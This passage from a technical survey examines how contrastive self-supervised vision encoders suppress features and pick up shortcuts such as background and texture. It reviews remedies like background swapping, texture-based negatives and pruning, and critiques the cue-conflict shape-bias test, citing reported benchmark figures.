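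Existing comparisons provide little basis for choosing between reconstruction and IFM. Li and colleagues compared their method, predictive contrastive learning, with contrastive baselines but not with IFM, and Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Reconstruction has produced the larger gains on badly suppressed features, but it needs a decoder and may preserve details that no later task uses.

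### Work from 2025 and 2026

The experiments described so far date from 2020 to 2024 and mostly use small or artificial datasets. Newer work still treats feature suppression as an open problem. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) builds on the propositions of Robinson and colleagues and attributes the suppression to the uniformity term, which several different features may each satisfy. It proposes easing the problem with unbalanced optimal transport, a looser way of matching distributions.

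Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace InfoNCE altogether. They also define suppression more practically, relative to a chosen list of features $h_1,\dots,h_q$. For each feature they measure the smallest error that a linear function of the representation can achieve:

$$e_j(f)=\inf_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\{h_j(X)-a^\top(f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X))\}^2\big].$$

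The representation suppresses features on the list if any of these errors is above zero. A feature therefore counts as suppressed even if the representation contains information about it but a linear probe cannot read it perfectly. The definition by Robinson and colleagues is much stricter, requiring that the representation contain no information about the feature.

Their loss treats each image as a class with two members, its two views, and applies a classical statistical measure of how well classes are separated:

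$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the representations of two views of the same image differ, and $\Sigma_B$ measures how much images differ from one another. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an encoder that optimises the underlying score lets a linear probe exactly recover the signals that change least between views. Random bits shared by both views never change, so they would rank at the top, and the guarantee does not stop them from displacing other signals unless the representation has room for everything.

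In a simulation, two classes formed curves in two coordinates, while 16 further coordinates contained noise. The views differed by a smaller amount of added noise, so the 16 irrelevant coordinates helped to identify each example. In a single reported run, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 58.0% with SimCLR and 85.3% with the new loss. The team also trained encoders on images of white blood cells and then fine-tuned them to recognise a rare leukaemia in 24 new patients. Accuracy was 75.0% (18 patients) with the new loss, 70.8% (17) with VICReg and 66.7% (16) with SimCLR. A difference of one or two patients is weak evidence, and the test does not show that suppression caused the other methods' lower accuracy. The experiments include no comparison with IFM or predictive contrastive learning.

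*Whence the Voice?* (2026) reports similar suppression in networks that learn to locate sounds in video by matching the audio with the images. When two sources sound at once, the one with the stronger initial match dominates training, which largely stops improving the other. The paper attributes this to the simplicity bias that Xue and colleagues described, made worse by a thresholding step that concentrates training on one region of the image.

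*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio encoders, argues that the kinds of differences between training examples matter more than the number of examples. This agrees with Proposition 2, since a feature that never differs within a comparison cannot help identify the match. The study questions the focus on loss functions, as most remedies take the dataset as given and change the loss or the choice of negatives.

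## The altered views and what they make the encoder ignore

The random alterations, or *augmentations*, determine which features an encoder can use to match two views and which it has to ignore. Random recolouring makes colour unreliable for matching. Random cropping changes the size and position of a bird, but two crops of a bird on a lake will usually both contain water, so the encoder can use the water to match them.

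Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, trained MoCo-v2 without random colour changes on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A linear probe reached 70.4%, against 77.9% for their standard model, probably because the encoder could match views by colour. But an encoder that ignores colour is less useful for telling apart flowers that differ mainly in colour.

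Most augmentations are general-purpose, so they may leave a particular spurious correlation untouched or even strengthen it. *Corner Cases* (2025) compared a network trained on ImageNet without augmentations to one trained with a modern set of them. The augmentations raised accuracy on three of four groups of test images and lowered it on the fourth, whatever the size of the object. The paper suggests that the augmentations may highlight spurious features. Both networks learned from labels, so this is only indirect evidence about contrastive training.

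### The augmentation graph

Hamidieh and colleagues analyse the effect of augmentations with a graph. Each possible view is a point, and the line between two points has a weight equal to the probability of producing both views from the same image:

$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\big].$$

Here $\bar x$ is an unaltered image and $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that the augmentations turn it into the view $x$. Close crops of a waterbird on a lake and a landbird on a lake may both show little but water and a few feathers. Crops like these link the two groups. Training pulls linked views together, so groups with strong links end up close in the representation.

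The simplest case has four groups of equal size, and the weight depends only on what two groups have in common. The paper uses the symbols α and β one way in its definitions and the other way in its formula, so it is safer to work the result out again with numbers. Suppose the weight is 0.60 within a group, 0.25 between groups with the same background but different classes, 0.10 between groups with the same class but different backgrounds, and 0.05 between groups that share neither. With the groups in the order waterbird on water, landbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on land, the weights form the matrix

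$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.25&0.10&0.05\\0.25&0.60&0.05&0.10\\0.10&0.05&0.60&0.25\\0.05&0.10&0.25&0.60\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under the spectral contrastive loss, the best encoder's representations, written as the rows of a matrix $F$, minimise $\lVert A-FF^\top\rVert_F^2$. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of $A$, which are patterns across the groups that multiplication by $A$ only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue.

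| Pattern | What it distinguishes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---:|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.00 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Water from land background | 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.70 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Waterbird from landbird | 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.40 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | Matching from mismatched background | 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30 |

An encoder with a limited number of outputs keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. With two outputs, it keeps the constant pattern and the background but loses the class. With three, it also keeps the class, but it scales each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the background coordinate is ±0.84 and the class coordinate only ±0.63, up to a common factor.

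This difference affects a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose the labelled examples are all waterbirds on water, at (0.84, 0.63), or landbirds on land, at (−0.84, −0.63). Either coordinate would separate them, but the widest margin comes from weighting each by its size, so a new image's score is 0.84 times its background coordinate plus 0.63 times its class coordinate. A waterbird on land scores −0.70 + 0.40 = −0.30 and is misclassified as a landbird. The rarity of waterbirds on land doesn't cause this error, because all four groups were equally common during pretraining. The gap between the two eigenvalues is always twice the gap between the two link weights, here 2 × (0.25 − 0.10), so background outweighs class whenever the augmentations link groups more strongly through the background than through the class.

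Hamidieh and colleagues do not restrict the labelled examples in this way when they state their conclusion, but the conclusion depends on the restriction. If the labelled examples cover all four groups, the background no longer separates the classes. A maximum-margin classifier in this model would then use only the class coordinate, provided the encoder had kept it.

### How strongly real groups are linked

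To estimate the links in real data, Hamidieh and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each pair of groups to tell them apart. It used features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. They tested the classifier on augmented images and used its error rate as a measure of *connectivity*. If cropping makes waterbirds on water look like landbirds on water, the classifier will often confuse the two. The table gives the average error in per cent.

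| Dataset | Same bias attribute, different class | Same class, different bias attribute | Both different |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colored MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |

On all four datasets, the classifier confused groups with the same bias attribute more often than groups with the same class, as the theory requires. The difference is large on Colored MNIST and small on MetaShift. The measurement is rough, though. Two kinds of bird on the same lake may be hard to tell apart even in unaltered pictures, and the error rate includes that difficulty. The augmentations also differed from those used in training, because the measurement left out blurring and training left out random colour changes.

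### Equal groups do not solve the problem

In supervised learning, a common remedy is to resample the training data so that rare groups appear more often. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this during pretraining with SimSiam, using group labels that are not normally available. They either matched the group proportions to those of the validation set, discarded images from the larger groups (downsampling), or repeated images from the smaller ones (upsampling). A probe trained on groups of equal size then gave these worst-group accuracies. Spurious CIFAR-10 consists of photographs with added lines whose colour correlates with the class.

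| Dataset | Original data | Matched to validation | Downsampled | Upsampled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 75.4% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 24.1% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% |

Upsampling gained 4.1 points on CelebA but lost more than 19 on Spurious CIFAR-10, and no strategy helped on every dataset. Another table in the paper lists the Colored MNIST baseline as 75.4%, but that is the upsampled score. The changes reported in that table are consistent only with a baseline of 80.7%.

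Resampling changes how often an image appears but not what its two views have in common, so the links through the background remain. Discarding or repeating images can also make the encoder worse overall. On Spurious CIFAR-10, upsampling cut average accuracy from 75.0% to 57.4%. This result comes from SimSiam, which compares the views of an image only with each other, and it may not extend to every self-supervised method. In a method with negatives, resampling would also change which images the encoder has to tell apart.

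In *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about sampling. They argue that the spurious variable and the label variable should be independent within each batch, and prove that training on such batches can give the best possible worst-case performance on new distributions. Unlabelled data have no annotations for either variable, so a separate latent-variable model has to infer what to balance. Their experiments on several out-of-distribution tasks support the method. But the guarantee depends on the inferred variables being the relevant ones, and the earlier experiments showed no consistent gain even with the true group labels.

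### Augmentations that erase a bias by luck

Some standard benchmarks are poor tests of contrastive learning. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, left Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds out of their self-supervised experiments because SimCLR encoders were already insensitive to the bias attribute. They do not explain this insensitivity, although they write in their introduction that self-supervised learning may struggle when a bias "remains after data augmentation".

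For Colored MNIST, the likely explanation is that SimCLR randomly recolours its views and colour is the bias attribute. Blurring and colour changes may also hide some of the damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10. The explanation fits Waterbirds less well, because forest and lake backgrounds still look different after recolouring. Park and colleagues started their main experiments from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may have helped on Waterbirds. Hamidieh and colleagues started from random weights and omitted colour changes, and their SimCLR encoder reached only 43.8% on the worst Waterbirds group.

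Cropping and recolouring are less likely to remove the bias by accident in the face datasets that Park and colleagues kept, because they do not hide a person's age or gender. When the task was to predict gender and age was the bias attribute, a probe on a SimCLR encoder reached 36.4% on bias-conflicting faces. A score on a coloured or corrupted benchmark is therefore little evidence about a self-supervised method unless one knows which augmentations it used.

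### Changing the background

Someone who knows that the background is the shortcut can design views to break it. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, first separate the object from its surroundings with a saliency detector, a network that marks the most conspicuous part of an image. They trained theirs without human annotations. They then compare three kinds of alteration:

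- *Removal* replaces the background with plain grey.
- *Random replacement* uses a background from another image in the batch.
- *Swapping* gives the two matching views different backgrounds and adds a negative that shows a different image's object on the anchor's background.

Swapping makes the background misleading, so an encoder that relies on it will tend to pick the wrong image. The other two methods only make the background less useful.

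The team tested the encoders on ImageNet and on ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad categories with versions that combine objects and backgrounds from different photographs. In the table, "misleading" means each object's background comes from the category after its own. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when backgrounds come from random images instead of images of the object's own category.

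| MoCo-v2 training | ImageNet | Misleading backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 67.7% | 67.0% | 11.1 points |
| With removal | 69.1% | 73.0% | 7.7 points |
| With swapping | 69.5% | 82.2% | 3.8 points |

Swapping backgrounds raised MoCo-v2's accuracy on the misleading backgrounds from well below a supervised network's 77.2% to above it. Longer training was no substitute for swapping, since the gap fell only to 10.0 points for standard MoCo-v2 and rose from 6.6 to 9.1 points for standard BYOL.

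In a control experiment, Ryali and colleagues removed the background only from the anchor, and ImageNet accuracy was 67.8%, almost the same as with no removal. MoCo reuses the matching views as later negatives, so removing their backgrounds too produces negatives with the same grey background as the anchor. Much of the benefit of grey backgrounds seems to come from these accidental matches, which background swapping creates deliberately.

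The same background augmentations hardly helped supervised training, raising ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to at most 76.6%. They also did not help a network that learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Ryali and colleagues suggest that background augmentations work best when training compares images with each other, since only then can a shared background make two images look alike. They measured ordinary accuracy in these two cases, so the networks might still have become less sensitive to misleading backgrounds.

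*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contrastive encoder itself to locate objects. Its method, ContraCAM, uses gradients to find the regions that most help to distinguish an image from others in the batch, then masks those regions and repeats the search to find more objects. The team first trains an ordinary encoder, uses it to mark the objects, and then trains a new encoder from scratch with altered views.

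One of these alterations, *background mixup*, blends the marked object into a background from another photograph. With MoCo-v2 and a smaller network than in the previous study, it raised accuracy on misleading backgrounds from 55.5% to 63.6%. Pasting objects with accurate human-made masks raised accuracy to 70.3%. Ryali and colleagues had found almost no difference in ordinary ImageNet accuracy between automatic and supervised masks. Mask quality may matter more when the background is misleading, although the two alterations Mo and colleagues compared differed in more than their masks.

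Too much mixing also made training difficult, and Mo and colleagues applied it to only 40% of views with MoCo-v2 and 30% with BYOL. Another weakness is that the most distinctive region, which their detector looks for, may not be the object of interest. In photographs of birds, the detector often marked the branch as well.

### Cropping around one object

Two random crops of a photograph may show different objects, such as a giraffe and the zebra beside it. Standard contrastive training treats the two crops as a match and teaches the encoder to represent giraffes and zebras alike. *Object-aware cropping*, the other alteration from Mo and colleagues, picks one of the boxes ContraCAM finds and takes both views from inside it.

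They tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. In single runs with MoCo-v2 trained on these scenes, a probe's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.1% on CIFAR-10, from 72.1% to 77.3% on flowers and from 22.9% to 25.5% on bird species. The gains on shifted data were smaller. Accuracy on sketches of the nine ImageNet categories rose from 41.4% to 43.1%.

Human-drawn boxes did not always work better. With MoCo-v2, they gave 22.6% on bird species, slightly less than using no boxes. Mo and colleagues attribute this to small objects, which are hard to tell apart as negatives and make training harder. BYOL, which uses no negatives, gained more from the human-drawn boxes than from the automatic ones on most tasks.

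### Negatives that keep only the texture

It is hard to remove every local detail from an image while keeping the object recognisable, but easy to do the reverse. Ge and colleagues therefore create a negative from the anchor image that keeps its colours and textures but destroys its overall shape, so that a dog becomes a jumble of fur. One version feeds two patches of the image to a texture-synthesis program, and the other cuts the image into random patches and tiles them.

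The loss gains one term in the denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(z^\top z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z^\top z_p/\tau)+\exp(\alpha z^\top z_{ns}/\tau)+\sum_n\exp(z^\top z_n/\tau)}.$$

Here $z$ represents the anchor, $z_p$ its matching view, $z_n$ an ordinary negative and $z_{ns}$ the jumbled image. $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalises similarity to the jumbled image. Because the jumbled image has the same fur, the encoder can no longer use fur to identify the match and must use something the jumbled image lacks, such as the outline of the dog.

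These negatives are hard, since a standard MoCo-v2 encoder gave an image and its patch-based jumble an average similarity of 0.30, compared with almost zero for ordinary negatives. The patch version worked better than texture synthesis, perhaps because it draws new patches each time. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, patch-based negatives with $\alpha=2$ raised accuracy from 77.9% to 79.4% and accuracy on sketches from 28.2% to 31.8%. With $\alpha=3$, sketch accuracy reached 34.0% but ordinary accuracy fell to 75.6%.

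Texture is a shortcut in some tasks but useful information in others. When Ge and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from zero to 3, the share of dogs classified as some kind of dog hardly changed, going from 97.8% to 97.7%, but the share assigned to the right breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%. Breeds often differ in their coats, so an encoder that relies less on texture loses information that helps distinguish them.

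The jumbled images also have nearly the same colours as the originals, so they can make up for missing colour augmentation. When Ge and colleagues added them to a MoCo-v2 model trained without random colour changes, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.4%. These patch-based negatives are one of the few remedies that anyone has compared with implicit feature modification. Under similar training settings, they reached 81.5% on ordinary images and 34.2% on sketches, against at most 81.2% and 31.9% for implicit feature modification. On all of ImageNet, though, they improved on standard MoCo-v2 only slightly, from 67.6% to 67.9% on ordinary images and from 17.5% to 18.6% on sketches, in a single run.

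### Generated views

The 2021 background experiments could only reuse backgrounds from existing photographs, but image generators can now create new ones. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use two existing networks to find and outline the object, and a third, FLUX.1-Fill, to paint four new backgrounds around it from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". Two versions of the same object then form a matching pair for contrastive training. After ten passes over the data, they fine-tune the encoder with GroupDRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss.

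On Waterbirds, the full method's worst-group accuracy was 92.5%. Without the contrastive stage but with the generated images, it was 89.6%, so the paired views add about three points beyond the extra images. However, the full method has little lead over two earlier methods, which scored 92.3% and 92.4% in the same comparison, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.4 points. On MetaShift the lead was larger, at 81.7% against 78.3%, but results also varied more between runs.

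The method is only partly self-supervised. It starts from a network trained on ImageNet, uses the class name to find the object, and needs group labels for fine-tuning. Yadav and colleagues also report that results depend on the quality and variety of the generated images. The paired views might be usable without labels, but their experiments don't show how well that would work.

Other recent methods generate views for general use. *GenView++* (2025) adjusts how much a generator may change each image, based on how prominent and complex its contents are, to vary the views while preserving what they show. *Positive Pair Geometry Matters* (2026) uses optimal transport to construct intermediate images between the original and a strongly altered view, and reports more compact and better-separated clusters. These clusters could still follow the background, so this result alone is not evidence against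 shortcuts. *$A^2$* (2026) argues more generally for intervening at the input, because reweighting examples or retraining a classifier acts only after the spurious feature has entered the representation.

### Pruning one branch when the shortcut is unknown

All the targeted alterations require someone to guess the shortcut in advance. Hamidieh and colleagues try to avoid this with LateTVG, short for late-layer transformation-based view generation, which alters the encoder instead of the image. Training runs as follows:

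1. Make two views of an image in the usual way.
2. Encode one with the ordinary encoder and the other with a pruned copy, whose smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero.
3. Compute the usual self-supervised loss between the two representations and update the ordinary encoder.
4. At intervals, make a new pruned copy from the updated encoder.

The researchers tried pruning 50% to 95% of the weights in the last three to five convolutional layers. They reason that these layers store both the target and the bias attribute, and that pruning damages the representation of rare examples most. The mismatch between the two branches should then raise the loss on those examples and increase their influence on training. This is a hypothesis, and the procedure does not specifically target the bias attribute.

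The table gives worst-group accuracy. The "top five" column averages the five best pruning settings.

| Dataset | SimSiam | SimSiam + LateTVG, best | SimSiam + LateTVG, top five | SimCLR | SimCLR + LateTVG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 45.5% | 59.3% |
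| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 51.9% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The best SimSiam scores are questionable. For MetaShift, the paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an average accuracy of 70.1%, but a model's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its average accuracy on the same test. The best scores for Colored MNIST and Waterbirds have the same problem. The top-five figures are consistent with their averages. They suggest a gain of about 18 points on MetaShift, rather than 37, and a loss on Colored MNIST.

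Even the improved Waterbirds scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. These encoders started from random weights and learned from fewer than 5,000 images. A SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet, with no special treatment, reached 79.3% on the worst group. On this dataset, more varied pretraining data helped far more than pruning.

Hamidieh and colleagues also repeated their connectivity measurement on the learned representations. On CelebA, the error between groups with the same bias attribute was initially higher than the error between groups with the same class, and LateTVG reversed this. The first fell from 18.9% to 15.8%, while the second rose from 15.7% to 17.9%. On Waterbirds, the first barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%, and the second rose from 9.4% to 13.5%, so the encoder still linked birds mainly through the background.

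A final test used Hard ImageNet, 15 categories in which networks tend to rely on the surroundings. With the object covered in grey, the standard encoder's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 61.6%. LateTVG scored between 50.7% and 59.5% on the covered images, depending on the setting. The researchers take this lower score as a sign that it relies less on the surroundings. But LateTVG also scored lower on the intact images, and covering the object lowered its accuracy by 17.6 to 18.5 points, compared with 17.9 for the standard encoder. Most of the difference between the encoders on the covered images therefore looks like a general loss of accuracy.

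## Tests of reliance on texture, shape and background

One way to test what an encoder relies on is to cover an object in grey and record the drop in accuracy. Results from such tests are easy to misread, because "the encoder relies on the background" can mean three things. A probe may be able to *decode* the background from the representation. A classifier built on the encoder may *use* the background, so that changing only the background changes the answers. Or this use may *harm* accuracy on data where the background no longer goes with the target. Each claim needs its own test, because a classifier can give no weight to a background that the encoder records, and it can use the background without losing accuracy as long as the background still goes with the target, as when waterbirds appear near water.

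Most of the scores below come from an encoder with a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so they describe the two together.

### The cue-conflict test

The best-known test of use sets shape against texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues published it in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The standard set has 1,200 of them, covering 16 categories. A classifier that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. If $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count these two kinds of answer,

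$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet labels. Its answers matched the shape on 11.7% of the test images and the texture on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. The calculation excludes the other 40% of images, on which its answers matched neither. People have a shape bias of 96%, according to Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*.

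These networks can learn shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained two of them on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The team attributes most of the texture bias to the training images and some of it to random cropping. A random crop may cover as little as 8% of a photograph, so it often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its texture. Training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 5.9 points. Contrastive methods depend on random crops, which probably push them towards texture too, although recolouring and blurring work against this.

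The team also froze networks trained on different tasks and trained a new classifier on top of each one. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. "Exemplar" training uses an older loss to give altered copies of an image similar representations, and BigBiGAN trains an encoder alongside an image generator.

| Training task | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
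| Labels, with SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% |

SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the tasks without labels, but training with labels and the same augmentations produced a higher one. The augmentations therefore seem to matter more than the loss. The shape bias ratio can mislead, as the rotation result shows. The rotation network's shape bias was ten points above that of ordinary supervised training, but it named the shape hardly more often, and nearly all the difference came from fewer texture answers.

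Architecture also affected shape bias. AlexNet, an older network, had a shape bias of 47.0% when trained on the rotation task. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, which lets each position weigh information from the positions around it, lowered the score only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape in cue-conflict images from the internal activations of frozen networks. Using the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50, the classifiers identified the shape in 66.2% of images, while the network's own output matched the shape in only 16.3%. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), yet the network's outputs mostly followed texture. Comparing decoding with the networks' outputs somewhat favours decoding, because the linear classifiers were trained on cue-conflict images and the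 networks were not. Even so, the results show that a network with a low shape bias can still represent shape.

### Self-supervised networks, supervised networks and people

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones, and compared both groups with 130,000 human responses. Most of the contrastive networks had a strong texture bias. SimCLR's was weaker, with 58.3% to 61.2% of its decisions following texture, depending on network size. Its shape bias was therefore about 40%, close to what Hermann and colleagues measured. But a supervised network, Inception-V3, had a similar texture bias, at 60.7%.

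The team also checked whether different classifiers fail on the same images. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time will agree, both right or both wrong, on 68% of images by chance alone. *Error consistency* measures agreement beyond that level:

$$\kappa=\frac{a-e}{1-e},$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two classifiers agree on 84% of images, $\kappa$ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Pairs of people averaged 0.32. Contrastive networks made the same errors as supervised networks about as consistently as supervised networks did among themselves, and neither group's errors matched those of people well. Under heavy noise, a supervised ResNet-50 answered "knife" to almost everything, while three of the contrastive networks answered "clock".

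SimCLR did unusually well on some distortions, such as uniform noise and low contrast, but Geirhos and colleagues could not say whether this was due to its loss or its augmentations. Overall, training without labels changed the networks' behaviour much less than one might have expected. However, all of them were convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier, and the conclusion does not hold for every later encoder.

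### Contrastive training and masked image modelling

Many later encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. Training these networks to reconstruct hidden patches (*masked image modelling*) became competitive with contrastive training. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet with either MoCo v3, a contrastive method, or SimMIM, a masked image modelling method.

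In MoCo v3, patches drew on information from far across the image, especially in the later layers, whereas in SimMIM they drew mostly on their neighbours. Recognising an outline requires information from a larger region than recognising a texture, so one would expect contrastive training to favour shape. Two behavioural tests supported this. On images with altered textures, a probe on MoCo v3 relied on shape more than a probe on SimMIM or even a supervised transformer did. Adding fine-grained noise, which disturbs texture more than outlines, lowered SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's. The same pattern appeared after fine-tuning.

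The long-range attention had a drawback in the later layers of MoCo v3, where every patch attended to almost the same regions, so the network lost much of what distinguished one patch from another. Park and colleagues use this to explain why contrastive encoders do better with a linear probe, while masked ones do better at detecting objects, which requires local detail. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar contrast mathematically, in which masked training produces diverse attention patterns and contrastive training collapses to global ones. Adding the two losses gave better results than either alone, both with a probe and after fine-tuning.

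The comparison confounds the training task with data augmentation. Contrastive methods usually recolour and blur their views, while masked methods rely much less on such changes. Hermann and colleagues found that these augmentations alone can nearly double a supervised network's shape bias.

### Criticism of the shape-bias score

Work from 2025 and 2026 has challenged the cue-conflict test itself. One objection is that the shape-bias score does not measure accuracy. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same 80% score as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Wolff and colleagues showed that blurring the test images is enough to raise the score. The shape bias of a large frozen network started at 60% and rose as they increased the blur.

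Papers also compute the score differently, so small differences between published scores may mean little. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median over categories, and other studies correct for accuracy.

The test images also have problems. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in them. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%. The usual test restricts the choice of labels, which can turn a network's second or third guess into its answer and raises these figures to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*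 (2025) that the texture fills the background as well as the object, and that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines.

Their main objection is that a network's preference between conflicting cues does not show how much it relies on either one. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue and still perform well without it. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed them to reduce texture, or converted them to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

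| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and not on texture. This slightly overstates their result, because they removed more shape than texture. By their own measurements, the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in an image, while the smoothing left about 52% of the texture. A network would probably have lost more accuracy if they had removed as much texture as shape. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that the basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did under every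 change. The experiment gives no figure for purely self-supervised encoders, because its networks learned from labels or captions. Some researchers already distinguish preference from reliance. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, describes its own cue-conflict result as a shift in preference, not as less reliance on texture.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate images. Its 6,000 images cover 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. For each image, they rank all the labels by the network's output and divide 1 by the rank of the correct label, so first place scores 1 and fourth place 0.25. The average score over the shape images is the network's *shape sensitivity*, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. On this test, three contrastive ResNet-50s favoured shape significantly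 more than a supervised baseline did, a difference that the old test did not detect. The team treats this as evidence that the new test is better, because it had expected contrastive training to favour shape. That reasoning is somewhat circular, and three networks are a small sample.

### Newer encoders

DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on 142 million images, gives quite different results from the contrastive networks of 2020. Kim and colleagues tested three DINOv2 encoders with a linear probe, and all three showed a significant shape bias on both the old and the new test. *Enhancing 2D Representation Learning with a 3D Prior* (2024) reports that further training on a 3D reconstruction task raised DINOv2's shape bias, with larger gains for larger encoders.

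Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested shape recognition without rewarding models for ignoring texture. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Textures and other local details are the same in both, so only the arrangement distinguishes them. A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly, which happens by chance about once in 81 tries.

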